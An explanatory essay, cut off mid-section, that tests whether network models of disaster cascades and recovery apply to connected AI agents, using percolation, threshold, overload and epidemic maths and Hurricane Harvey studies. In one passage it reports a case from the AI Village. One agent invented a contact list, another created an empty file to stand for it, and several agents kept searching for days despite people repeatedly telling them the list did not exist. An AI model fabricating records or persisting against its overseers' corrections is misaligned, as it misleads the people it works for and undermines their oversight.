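# Do network models of disaster spread and recovery apply to failures in connected AI systems?

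## The question and the terms it needs

Network models of disaster describe floods, power cuts and the recovery from them as processes that spread through connected parts, such as streets, neighbourhoods, shops or power lines. Researchers use these models to work out how far a failure will spread, how long recovery will take and where early repair would help most. *Network dynamics of community resilience and recovery* (2025), an overview of six such studies, calls the approach a new frontier in disaster research.

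AI systems now form networks too. Many companies run AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over several steps, alone or with other agents. These companies rely on models from a few providers, and some agents act on what other agents write. An outage at a provider can stop many agents at once, and one agent's mistake can carry over into the next agent's work. Do the disaster models also describe these failures, and could they help an operator decide what to repair first?

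People return to a flooded neighbourhood partly because the areas around it have reopened. *Network diffusion model reveals recovery multipliers and heterogeneous spatial effects* (Liu and Mostafavi, 2023) uses this idea to model recovery in the Houston area after Hurricane Harvey. Each area in the model has a threshold between 0 and 1, and it recovers once the share of its neighbours that have recovered reaches that threshold. For example, an area with six neighbours and a threshold of 0.5 recovers once three of them have.

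A company's customer-service agent may run on one provider's model. When the provider's service fails, the agent stops, and when the service returns, the agent can work again. Both this case and the neighbourhood can be drawn as dots joined by lines, but the lines represent different relationships. The neighbourhood needs help from any three of its neighbours and helps them in return. The agent needs one particular provider, gives it nothing it needs to run, and gains nothing when the provider's other customers recover.

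### Nodes, links and hubs

A node is one unit in a network, such as a neighbourhood, a cloud service or an agent. A link is a relation between two nodes. Whoever maps the network decides what counts as a node or a link. For example, *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) uses a power-grid map in which each node is a transmission line and a link joins two lines that meet at a substation.

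A cascade is a series of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones. The failures need not spread from neighbour to neighbour. Yang and colleagues point out that when a transmission line fails, the current takes other routes and may overload a line some distance away.

The giant component is the largest connected part of a network, when it holds a sizeable share of all the nodes. Removing enough nodes breaks it into small pieces. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) explain in their review, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, that many studies track its size because researchers assume a system must at least be connected to work, whatever its purpose. That assumption is reasonable for roads but less obviously right for AI deployments, because a model provider's customers don't need to reach one another. A company's agent can still work in a network that has broken into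 small pieces, as long as its own supplier is running.

A centrality score measures how important a node's position in the network is. The simplest score counts a node's links. Another, betweenness, counts how often the node lies on the shortest path between two others. A hub is a node with far more links than most. Hubs hold a network together when nodes fail at random, because random failures seldom hit a hub, but the network breaks up quickly if somebody removes the hubs first.

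A recovery multiplier is a node whose early recovery makes many other nodes recover sooner. Liu and Mostafavi, who introduced the term, looked for multipliers without assuming they would be hubs. They used a search algorithm to try out sets of areas, treating each set as recovered from the start, and find the set that left the most areas recovered after 14 weeks. This method identifies multipliers by their effect on recovery, whereas a centrality score depends only on a node's position in the network. The two may not pick out the same nodes, so the overlap needs to be checked in each case.

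### Dependency networks and communication networks

A dependency link means that one node can't work without another. A communication link means that one agent's output enters another agent's input. The two networks are easy to confuse because two agents can have both kinds of link between them, but the networks fail differently. In a dependency network, a node stops when its supplier stops, and somebody usually notices. In a communication network, every agent may keep running and answering promptly while passing on something false or unsafe.

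*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list and asked another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

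Nothing was down during those four days, so a monitor that checked only whether each agent was running would have shown no fault. Restarting the agents might not have helped, because the false record was in the shared files and in the agents' stored memory. The falsehood also spread partly through a file, without any message between agents, so a map of who messaged whom would have missed an important link.

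Errors can build up more gradually than that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, includes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At the start, the model correctly answered about 96 percent of factual questions about the articles. By the eighth rewrite, it correctly answered under 60 percent. A network model in which each node is either working or failed cannot represent this kind of damage, because every rewriting step produced an article and so would count as working.

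Network theorists make a distinction that sounds similar. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) separates dependency links from "connectivity links". A node that has only connectivity links fails when it loses its connection to the main body of the network, while a node with a dependency link can fail as soon as its partner does, however well connected it remains. Connectivity links keep a node attached whether or not what passes along them is true, so they differ from communication links in the sense used here.

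They found that when all links are connectivity links, networks with large hubs withstand random failures better than networks with the same average number of links but no large hubs. When enough dependency links are added, the networks with hubs become the more fragile ones. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to a network's fragility unless we know which are connectivity links and which are dependency links.

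The links between AI agents may also change. Liu and Mostafavi assume a fixed topology, meaning that the set of links stays the same while recovery spreads. Neighbourhoods don't move, but agents can open a new channel, drop an old one or start using a different service. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats such "network rewiring" as a separate class of problem from errors in what the network carries.

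### Contagion and common cause

Contagion is spread from node to node along links. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) defines it as the causal effect of what happens to one node on what later happens to another. A common cause is a single outside event or shared component that makes many nodes fail without any spread between them.

Suppose a company has three agents check each supplier's invoice and pays when at least two approve. All three approve an invoice that charges far too much. Perhaps the first agent misread the amount and the other two read its note and went along, which would be contagion. Or perhaps all three looked up the price in the same out-of-date list and would each have approved the invoice alone, in which case the failures had a common cause. A map of the agents would show three linked, failed nodes in both cases.

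The order of events can't show whether one failure caused another, because a shared cause can take effect at different times. Ogburn imagines two students who move to a part of town where fast-food restaurants then replace the grocery shop and the gym. One gains weight at once and the other some months later. If they are friends, one may seem to have influenced the other, even though both were responding to the change in their neighborhood. Likewise, the three agents may have opened the bad price list at different times.

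In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove more generally that if some unrecorded trait affects both who forms links with whom and how each one behaves, observation cannot separate contagion from similarity without strong extra assumptions. The problem seems especially bad for agents, since a team that connects several agents may well have built them on the same model with similar instructions. But operators, unlike sociologists, can often run an agent again without the other agent's message and see whether it makes the same mistake. When an incident is already over and the logs are incomplete, operators have only observational data, as sociologists do.

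Which remedy helps depends on the cause. Shalizi and Thomas give the example of two friends who jump off a bridge. Holding back the first tends to keep the second from jumping if the second was following the first, but not if both jumped because the bridge was collapsing. In the invoice example, the company can deal with contagion by hiding each agent's answer until all three have voted. Hiding the answers does nothing about a bad price list, for which the company needs a second source of prices.

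Reid and colleagues find both routes in groups of agents that settle on a shared wrong answer. One is conformity, where agents move towards the answer the others seem to favour. The other is similarity between the underlying models. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, so models can evidently make the same error without communicating.

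Even using different models addresses only one kind of common cause. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a simulation much like the invoice case, with three reviewers and a two-out-of-three rule. When the reviewers shared one faulty source of evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 percent of the time. Changing only the model labels lowered this to 96.8 percent, while giving the reviewers separate routes to the evidence lowered it to 6.7 percent. Separate routes also made the reviewers disagree far more often, which could warn an operator that something upstream was wrong. The researchers programmed how the reviewers behave, so these figures illustrate the logic and do not measure real models, and a real second model might have spotted the bad source.

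Contagion and common cause can also occur in the same event. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) notes that a common-cause failure can set off a cascade. Power companies must run their grids so that no single outage starts a cascade, but a storm can take out several lines together. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) treats these joint outages as a significant source of risk that earlier studies often missed because they assumed the first failures were independent.

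A provider's outage counts as propagation if the network model includes the provider as a node, because the failure then spreads along dependency links to its customers. If the model includes only the customers, the outage is a common cause of their failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly "propagate" to every application built on its models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, lists shared models under propagation between systems and also calls them "common-mode exposure", while admitting that evidence is sparse.

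Either way, one customer's failure does not by itself bring down another, so there is no recovery multiplier among customers in this outage. Recovery should start with the provider. Customers can still protect themselves, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

### What "transfer" could mean

A claim that disaster models "apply" to AI systems can mean at least four things, and they are not equally hard to establish.

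In the weakest sense, network models apply to connected AI systems if the same vocabulary fits. One can list the nodes and links of an AI deployment and speak of cascades and hubs. Almost any system with parts passes this test, so passing it shows little.

A stronger claim is that AI systems show the same qualitative patterns as the disaster models. For example, damage might stay small up to some point and then spread through nearly everything, as it does in some models of power grids. Artime and colleagues work at this level, setting aside the details of particular systems to look for large-scale patterns common to many. Evidence for the claim has to come from AI systems themselves, since a simulation with the pattern built in is weak evidence.

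A still stronger claim is that the same ranking of critical nodes applies to both, so the kind of node that matters most in a disaster network, such as the best-connected one, is also the one to protect or repair first in an AI network. There is reason for caution even without considering AI. Artime and colleagues compared methods of breaking up real networks, scoring each by how much of the network stayed connected as nodes were removed, so a lower score was better. Removing the best-connected remaining node at each step scored, on average, 14 percent worse than the best method in biological networks and 23 percent worse in social ones. In technological networks, its score was about five and a half times that of the best method.

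Results for the technological networks varied widely around their average. On California's roads the score was nearly nine times the best score, but on one map of the internet it was only 17 percent worse than the best. A rule for picking critical nodes can therefore do much worse on a road network than on the internet, and it is an open question which of the two AI dependencies resemble. The tests also covered only the removal of nodes, and the best node to remove is not necessarily the best one to repair.

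The strongest claim is that a model fitted to one system correctly predicts the size, speed or duration of failures in another. Ogburn explains that an estimate of contagion extends to a new population only if the true effect is the same there. The thresholds that Liu and Mostafavi fitted, which average about a third, describe Houston after one hurricane, and there is no reason to expect them in a group of agents. A more modest version would keep the equations, refit them to AI failures, and test them on failures not used in the fitting.

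How well a model must transfer depends on who uses it. An operator deciding what to repair first only needs the ranking to be right, but an insurer setting a premium needs accurate numbers.

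## Four mathematical models of how failure spreads

The mathematical models behind network studies of disaster differ in what makes a node fail. In percolation on interdependent networks, a node fails when it is no longer connected to the main body of its network or when it loses a node it depends on. In the threshold model, it fails once a set share of its neighbours has failed. In overload models, it fails when other nodes' failures leave it with more load than it can carry. In epidemic models, each failed neighbour has some chance of passing the failure on to it. A well-connected node can therefore be a weak point in one model and hard to bring down in another.

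### Percolation on interdependent networks

Percolation theory starts with one network and random damage. Suppose we link nodes at random, with an average of k links each, and then destroy all but a random fraction p of them. How large is the giant component of the remaining network?

Let P be its size, as a fraction of all the original nodes. A node belongs to the giant component if it survived the damage, which has probability p, and if at least one of its neighbours belongs too. On average, kP of a node's neighbours belong. In a large random network the actual number varies around that average in a known way (a Poisson distribution), and the chance that it is zero is exp(−kP). So

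P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

When P is small, the right-hand side is close to pkP, so P can be above zero only if pk is greater than 1. The giant component therefore vanishes at p = 1/k. With four links per node, this threshold is 0.25, so three quarters of the nodes must be lost before the network falls apart. The giant component shrinks smoothly towards zero as p falls towards 0.25.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled two such networks that depend on each other. In their example, the stations in a power network depend on computers for control, and the computers depend on the stations for electricity. Each station is paired with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other. A node must also belong to the giant component of its own network to work, so any piece that breaks off fails.

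Failures pass back and forth between the power grid and the computer network. Some stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them. This cuts some of the surviving stations off from the main grid, so they fail too and take down their own computers. Because the computer network's links join different pairs than the grid's links do, these losses isolate a different set of computers. The stations that need those computers then fail, which breaks up the grid further. The cascade continues until a round cuts off nothing new.

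Suppose both networks have four links per node and the first failure destroys 30 percent of the stations. By the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, the share of nodes still working falls from 70 percent to 65 when the grid breaks up, to 59 when the computer network does, and then to 57 and 56, where it settles. If the first failure destroys 40 percent instead, the share falls from 60 percent to 53, 43, 39 and 36. Losses then slow to about 1.5 points per step for several steps, and the share is just under 30 percent at the eighth step. After that the losses grow again, and no working nodes are left at the fifteenth step.

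An operator watching the middle of that cascade might well think it was dying out. A 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, shows the same pattern in simulated networks of 128,000 nodes. Close to the collapse point, the giant component stays nearly the same size for many steps and then suddenly drops to zero.

Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, give a short way to find the collapse point. To work, a node now needs at least one neighbour in the shared giant component in each of the two networks. The links in one network are independent of those in the other, so the two probabilities multiply. Allowing for the nodes destroyed at the start, this gives

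P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

If we write y for kP, the equation becomes

pk = y / (1 − exp(−y))².

For a single network, the same step gives y / (1 − exp(−y)), without the square, which approaches 1 as y approaches 0. With the square, the right-hand side grows without limit as y approaches 0, and its lowest value is 2.4554, at y = 1.2564. If pk is below 2.4554, the equation has no solution above zero, so there is no giant component.

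The coupled networks therefore collapse at p = 2.4554/k. With four links per node, this threshold is 0.61, compared with 0.25 for a single network. At the threshold, the shared giant component still holds 1.2564/k of the nodes, or about 31 percent, but a little more damage reduces it to zero.

The drop is abrupt because a small shared component can't persist. If it held 1 percent of the nodes, a node with four links would have about a 4 percent chance of touching it in one network but only about a 0.15 percent chance of touching it in both, far too low to keep 1 percent of the nodes in the component.

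Buldyrev and colleagues explain why dependency links turn hubs into a weakness. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node gets cut off. Also, if the average number of links stays the same, a network with more hubs must have more nodes with very few links, and those are easy to isolate.

All of this assumes that every node needs a partner. Havlin and colleagues note that some real servers have emergency power and can keep running when the local station fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, found that the collapse becomes gradual when enough nodes can work alone, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks. Suppose that every node in network B depends on network A, and that both are fairly dense and have the same average number of links. B's collapse changes from abrupt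 to gradual when fewer than about 21 percent of A's nodes depend on B, so nearly four fifths of them would have to work without it.

If none of A's nodes depends on B, damage crosses from A to B once and can't come back. This is usually the case with a model provider and its customers. An AI version of the back-and-forth cascade requires a loop. For example, a company might use an agent to restart its servers when they fail, but run the agent on those same servers.

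### The dispute over abrupt collapse

Son and colleagues confirmed that coupled random networks collapse abruptly, but disputed that coupling always makes collapse more abrupt. They also studied lattices, regular grids where each node links only to its nearest neighbours. In their model, each node needs connections in two lattices at once, and links are missing at random from each lattice. In both two and three dimensions, the giant component shrank continuously to zero, and near the end it shrank less sharply than in a single lattice. Many real networks, such as transport and telephone networks, have mostly local links, so Son and colleagues suggested that they might behave more like lattices than like random networks.

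*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) seems to contradict this. It also studies two coupled lattices and reports an abrupt collapse as soon as any share of the nodes, however small, depends on the other lattice.

The two results differ because of the length of the dependency links. Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, varied how far away a node's partner could be. When partners were at the same position, the lattices behaved like a single network and collapsed gradually once fewer than 59 percent of the nodes survived. When partners could be about eight or more steps away, the collapse was abrupt. The lattices were most fragile when the limit was about eight steps, collapsing once fewer than 74 percent of the nodes survived. When partners could be anywhere, the threshold was 68 percent.

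Li and colleagues explain why dependency links of medium length are the worst. Random damage sometimes clears a hole in the lattice. Nodes just outside the hole may have had partners inside it, so many of them fail and the hole widens. Its new edge is weak for the same reason. If the hole is wide enough compared with the length of the links, it keeps growing until the whole system fails. When the links are very long, the damage from any one hole is spread too thinly to start this process.

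The length of the links inside each network also affects whether coupled networks collapse abruptly or gradually. Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, placed nodes along a line and made links less likely the further apart two nodes were. The collapse was abrupt when long links were fairly common and gradual when they were rarer. But when each node's partner was chosen at random from the other network, the collapse was abrupt in both cases.

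So Son and colleagues were right that coupling doesn't always make a collapse more abrupt, though other researchers correctly found abrupt collapses in networks with long or random dependency links. AI services seem closer to the long-link case, because a company can easily run its agents on a model in a data centre on another continent. But their links are far from random, since most lead to a few providers.

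Grassberger (2015), in *Percolation transitions in the survival of interdependent agents on multiplex networks*, found different behaviour in almost every kind of network he simulated, and he warns against applying results for random networks to real systems. He also cautions that the steps of the cascade are steps in a calculation, not units of real time, so fifteen steps might take a second or a week. Finally, he questions the rule that only the giant component works. If a power failure in central Italy cut the north off from the south, that would be a catastrophe in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. Grassberger writes that people there "would be perfectly happy" as long as Milan and Naples each had working local networks.

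### The threshold model

Threshold models came from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

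If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds differ by only one person, and their average willingness to riot is almost the same. In general, if a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The riot stops growing when those two shares are equal.

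Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies the same idea to a network, where each node responds only to its neighbours. As in Liu and Mostafavi's Houston model, a node switches once a large enough share of its neighbours has, but the switch can represent a failure or an opinion instead of recovery. A node that has switched never switches back.

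A well-connected node is harder to tip under this rule because each neighbour is a smaller share of the total. Suppose every node has a threshold of 0.18. One failed neighbour is enough to tip a node with five neighbours, because it makes up 20 percent of them. A node with 20 neighbours needs four of them to fail. In general, a single failed neighbour can tip a node with k neighbours only if the node's threshold is 1/k or lower. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable.

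When a cascade starts from one node in a large, sparse network, hardly any node has two failed neighbours at first, so the cascade can spread only through vulnerable nodes, which fail when a single neighbour does. Watts therefore proposed that a cascade can become very large only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component of their own. Once the cascade has spread through them, other nodes begin to have several failed neighbours, and even those that were hard to tip fail.

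Adding links therefore helps a cascade spread at first, but eventually stops it. With thresholds of 0.18, Watts found large cascades only when nodes had an average of between about one and six neighbours. With fewer links, the network is split into disconnected parts, so a cascade can't spread far. With more, most nodes have too many neighbours for the failure of one to make them fail.

Near the upper limit, the network almost always looks safe. In one set of 1,000 trials there, using 1,000 nodes, Watts saw 999 cascades stay small and one spread through the whole network. The shock that started it looked no different from the others. A long record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe.

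Hubs are hard to tip, but once tipped they reach many other nodes. Watts found that in sparse networks the best-connected node is far more likely than an average node to set off a large cascade. In a network close to one of the limits, the ratio of the two probabilities is roughly the best-connected node's number of links divided by the average number. In dense random networks, the best-connected node has only slightly more links than the rest, so it is only slightly more likely to set off a large cascade. Most large cascades in these networks start from ordinary nodes because there are more of them.

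These results depend on a node being able to lose some neighbours and keep working. A node that can keep working when some of its dependencies fail is called tolerant. A strict node fails if any input is missing, so extra links make it more likely to fail. If each input has an independent 1 percent chance of being down, a strict node with five inputs is down about 5 percent of the time, and one with 20 inputs about 18 percent. A tolerant node with 20 inputs that fails only when at least four are down would be down about 0.004 percent of the time. An agent that needs its model, database and login service all at once is strict, while an agent that can choose among several models can tolerate losing one of them.

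For communication links, the rule could describe agents that adopt an answer once a large enough fraction of the others have. Suppose six agents read one another's messages and each has a threshold of 0.3. If one agent is wrong, each of the others sees one wrong answer in five, so none of them switch. If two are wrong, each of the other four sees two in five, so all four switch. Watts's formulas assume a large network with few short loops, so they don't cover a group like this, but the rule is easy to apply by hand. We would need experiments to find out whether real agents have thresholds.

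### Overload

*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models a different kind of failure, in which a node breaks because it has to take over work from others. Each pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. A node's load is the traffic that passes through it, which equals its betweenness centrality, a count of the shortest paths through it. Its capacity is its starting load plus a fixed fraction of that load, called the margin. With a margin of 0.5, each node can carry one and a half times its starting load.

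In the model in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, when a node fails, the traffic that used to pass through it takes other routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the traffic moves again. This repeats until every surviving node can carry its load.

In a ring of six nodes, two units of traffic pass through each node on their way between other nodes. Pairs on opposite sides have two equally short routes and split their traffic between them. Removing one node turns the ring into a line of five, and all traffic between the two halves of the line has to pass through the middle node. Its load rises from two units to four, and its two neighbours' loads rise to three. With a margin of 0.5, each node can carry three units, so the neighbours survive but the middle node fails, leaving two separate pairs. With a margin of 1, each node could carry four units,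 so the middle node would survive and all five nodes would stay connected.

The node that failed in this example was directly opposite the one we removed, as far away as possible, while the removed node's neighbours survived. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example of this in a larger network, using a version of the model in which links overload instead of nodes. It concludes that looking only at the area around the first failure isn't enough to judge its effects.

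Motter and Lai found that when load is very unevenly distributed, disabling a single key node can bring down much of the network. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), a review, adds that in networks with large hubs, the damage depends strongly on how many links or how much load the first failed node had. The importance of central nodes is partly built into the model, which defines a node's work by its centrality. In systems where work is distributed differently, a node's position could be a poor guide to how much load its failure would shift to other nodes.

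Traffic between AI providers probably follows another pattern, since customers switch to whichever backup they have arranged. Suppose three providers carry equal traffic, one goes down, and its customers divide evenly between the other two. Each now has 50 percent more traffic to handle. Under Motter and Lai's rule, both fail if they had room for only 40 percent more, but there is no cascade if they had room for 60 percent more. A real provider might only slow down or turn some requests away, which the model doesn't represent.

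*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) examines how closely networks should be connected. In its model, load builds up at random, and a node that reaches its capacity sheds load onto its neighbours. Adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades in each less likely, because load could escape into the other network. Adding too many made large cascades more likely again, because each network received the other's cascades and the new links let the whole system hold more load, which could feed a bigger cascade. The risk of large cascades was lowest with an intermediate number of links.

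In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, by contrast, coupling only makes the networks more vulnerable to failure. The results differ because each link between networks in this model is a dependency, and so another way to fail, whereas links in the model of Brummitt and colleagues give a network somewhere to send excess load. An agreement to use a second provider in an emergency is a link of the second kind, while a login service that two providers both require is a dependency. *Multilayer network science*, a review by Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), similarly reports that coupling can strengthen or weaken the processes that run on networks, depending on how the networks' structures are related.

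### Epidemic spread

Epidemic models treat failure as an infection. An infected node infects each healthy neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate μ. These two rates and the shape of the network determine whether a small outbreak grows.

Let x_i be the probability that node i is infected. This probability falls as the node recovers and rises as its neighbours infect it. Early on, nearly every node is healthy, so we can ignore the small chance that a neighbour's attempt is wasted on a node that already has the infection. That gives

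dx_i/dt = β × (the sum of x_j over all nodes j that can infect i) − μx_i.

Now look for a pattern of infection that can grow or shrink without changing shape. In such a pattern, the neighbours' probabilities add up to the same multiple of a node's own probability, whichever node we pick. If that multiple is λ, the equation becomes

dx_i/dt = (βλ − μ)x_i,

and the infection grows if βλ is greater than μ. The possible values of λ are the eigenvalues of the table that records who can infect whom. The largest of them in absolute value is the spectral radius. A small outbreak therefore grows if the transmission rate times the spectral radius is greater than the recovery rate.

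For six nodes, we can find the spectral radius λ by hand. If every node in a ring has the same probability, the sum over its two neighbours is twice its own value, so λ is 2. In a complete graph, where every node is linked to every other, the same argument gives 5. A star has one central node linked to five outer ones. If the centre has value c and each outer node has value u, then 5u = λc and c = λu, so λ² = 5 and λ is about 2.24.

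| Six nodes arranged as | Links | Spectral radius | Transmission rate above which an outbreak grows, if the recovery rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Star | 5 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 0.20 |
| One-way chain | 5 | 0 | None |

The star has fewer links than the ring but a larger spectral radius, because its centre can catch the infection from any outer node and pass it to all the others. Protecting the centre lowers the spectral radius to 0, while protecting an outer node lowers it only to 2. In the ring and the complete graph, every node has the same position, so it doesn't matter which one we protect.

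The condition treats the infections of neighbouring nodes as if they were independent, so it partly counts a node as able to reinfect the neighbour it caught the infection from. It therefore overestimates how easily infection spreads. In a network with two-way links, a small outbreak will shrink when the condition fails, but it may still die out when the condition holds.

In a one-way chain, the first node can infect only the second, the second only the third, and so on to the sixth. A multiple above zero is impossible because it would force every node's value to zero. No node can infect the first, so its sum is zero and its value must be zero, which makes the second node's value zero, and so on down the chain. The spectral radius is therefore 0, and the condition for growth fails at any transmission rate.

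A failure can still travel the whole chain. If the transmission rate is nine times the recovery rate, an infected node has a 90 percent chance of infecting the next one before recovering, and the infection has a 59 percent chance of reaching the last node, five links away. The infection can't return to earlier nodes and multiply, so the outbreak ends once each node has recovered. If nodes never recover, all six end up infected.

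This matters for AI because developers often arrange agents in a line, with one agent researching, the next writing and another checking. The spectral radius of this arrangement is 0, which means an error can't keep circulating, but the final report can still contain it. If the last agent's output also goes back to the first, the spectral radius rises to 1, and errors can circulate indefinitely.

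Epidemic models assume that each contact with an infected neighbour carries the same independent risk. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls this simple contagion. In complex contagion, as in the threshold model, a node becomes infected only when a certain number or share of its neighbours are infected. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, compares the two on networks where nodes have similar numbers of links. If the average is 10 links, an epidemic can spread widely when the transmission rate is more than a tenth of the recovery rate. Under the threshold model, large cascades are possible only when the thresholds are below about a tenth. Adding links therefore makes the epidemic condition easier to meet but the threshold condition harder.

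A developer who wants to stop errors from spreading through a group of agents therefore needs to know which kind of contagion is involved. If one bad message can mislead an agent, having it read messages from fewer agents should help. But if an agent adopts a claim only when a large share of the others agree, having it read messages from more of them may be safer, provided that most of them are right.

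### What the models hold fixed

In all four models, nodes can lose links during a cascade but can't make new ones. Each model also holds other things fixed, but these differ between models.

| Model | What it holds fixed | AI failure it would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation on interdependent networks | Which nodes need each other, and the rule that only the giant component works | An outage in which two systems need each other, such as servers and the agent that restarts them |
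| Threshold model | Each node's threshold, and the rule that a node never switches back | Agents that adopt a wrong answer once enough others have, or a service that fails when too many of its inputs are down |
| Overload | Each node's capacity, and the rule for where a failed node's work goes | Traffic from a failed provider overwhelming the backups |
| Epidemic spread | The transmission and recovery rates, and the independence of each contact | A false record or harmful instruction that can mislead an agent in a single exposure |

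## Disaster studies: floods as contagion and areas that speed recovery

Hurricane Harvey flooded much of the Houston area in late August 2017. Researchers have used records of the storm to fit an epidemic model of how roads flood and drain, and a threshold model of how neighbourhoods recover.

### Flooded roads as an epidemic

Fan, Jiang and Mostafavi (2020), in *A network percolation-based contagion model of flood propagation and recession*, used traffic data to infer which roads were flooded. A data company had recorded the average speed on 19,712 roads in Harris County every five minutes. They counted a road as flooded when its record showed no speed, and government reports confirmed most of these cases. They then divided the county into squares 400 metres wide, kept the squares that contained roads, and linked squares that shared a border.

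Each square in their model is open, exposed, flooded or recovered. An exposed square still carries traffic but lies in the path of the water. Let f, e and c be the shares of squares that are open, exposed and flooded, and let k be the average number of neighbours. Then

de/dt = βkcf − αe

dc/dt = αe − μc.

Here β is the rate at which flooded squares expose their neighbours, α is the rate at which exposed squares flood, and μ is the rate at which flooded squares drain.

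These equations give the number of flooded squares but not their locations, so Fan and colleagues added a rule for placing them. If the equations predict 50 more flooded squares, the 50 dry squares with the largest share of flooded neighbours flood next. When the water goes down, the squares with the smallest share of flooded neighbours drain first.

The model predicted the flood 4, 8 or 12 hours ahead, starting each time from the last observed map. At most time steps, about 90 percent of the squares it marked as flooded were flooded, and it found about 90 percent of the flooded squares. It did worst at the beginning. The first roads to flood depend on where the rain falls, and the model contains no information about rain.

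Some flooding spreads as water runs from one street to the next, but neighbouring streets also get the same rain and often lie at the same height. It is therefore a good guess that squares next to flooded ones will flood, whether the water spreads or the rain fills them all. Near the peak, when the flood changes slowly, using the last map as the prediction might also score well. Fan and colleagues don't report how their model compares with that prediction.

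The fitted values also raise doubts. The search for β started at 1 and ended at 0.9998 for all three step lengths. Fan and colleagues conclude that step length does not affect the model's ability to predict the spread. But the data may hardly constrain β, which would also explain why the search barely moved it. They found similar results from nearby starting values, but starting far from 1 would have been a better test.

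They also calculate a reproduction number, β/μ, and get 1.20 with 4-hour steps, 2.45 with 8-hour steps and 3.70 with 12-hour steps. A true reproduction number would not depend on the step length, just as someone with measles infects the same number of people whether a doctor counts the cases daily or weekly. Changing the unit of time should multiply β and μ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But in these fits, β stayed the same while μ fell from 0.83 to 0.41 and then 0.27, so the ratio rose almost in proportion to the step length.

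Part of the explanation may be that Fan and colleagues counted a road as flooded for a whole step if its speed data was missing at any time during that step, so longer steps show more flooding. They take the rising ratio to mean that floods change little within four hours, and they recommend checking the roads every four hours. That may be good advice, but the ratio is poor evidence for it.

The formula also leaves out the number of neighbours. In the model's equations, a flooded square exposes others at rate βk, so early in the flood it exposes βk/μ squares before it drains. With three neighbours per square, for example, the three reproduction numbers would be 3.6, 7.4 and 11.1.

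Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Local floods induce large-scale abrupt failures of road networks*, modelled the same flood without any spread from road to road. They laid a map of the maximum observed flooding over the road network and counted intersections as failed if they were under water or if the flood had cut them off from the largest connected part of the network. The failures in their model included 90.6 percent of the reported road closures and 94.1 percent of the reported flooded streets.

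These scores are not directly comparable with those of Fan and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues started from a map of the whole flood instead of predicting the next few hours, and their percentages exclude roads that the model wrongly marked as failed. Still, a model that treats the flood as an outside force can match most of the reports, so the epidemic model's accuracy does not show that flooding is contagious.

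### Recovery in Houston's neighbourhoods

Liu and Mostafavi used phone location data to find when people resumed visits to essential places such as petrol stations, grocery shops and pharmacies. They counted an area as recovered once visits had stayed at 90 percent of their pre-storm level for three days. After dropping areas with very few visits, they had 2,010 areas and linked those that shared a border or a corner. This produced 6,079 links, or about six neighbours per area on average.

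Every area in the threshold model has a threshold. Liu and Mostafavi set it to zero for the 750 areas that had recovered in under two weeks, so in the model these areas recover at the end of week 2 whether or not their neighbours have. They set the other thresholds with a genetic algorithm, which starts with several random lists of thresholds and favours those that best match the data. It then swaps parts between lists, makes small random changes and repeats the process, in this case for 10,000 rounds.

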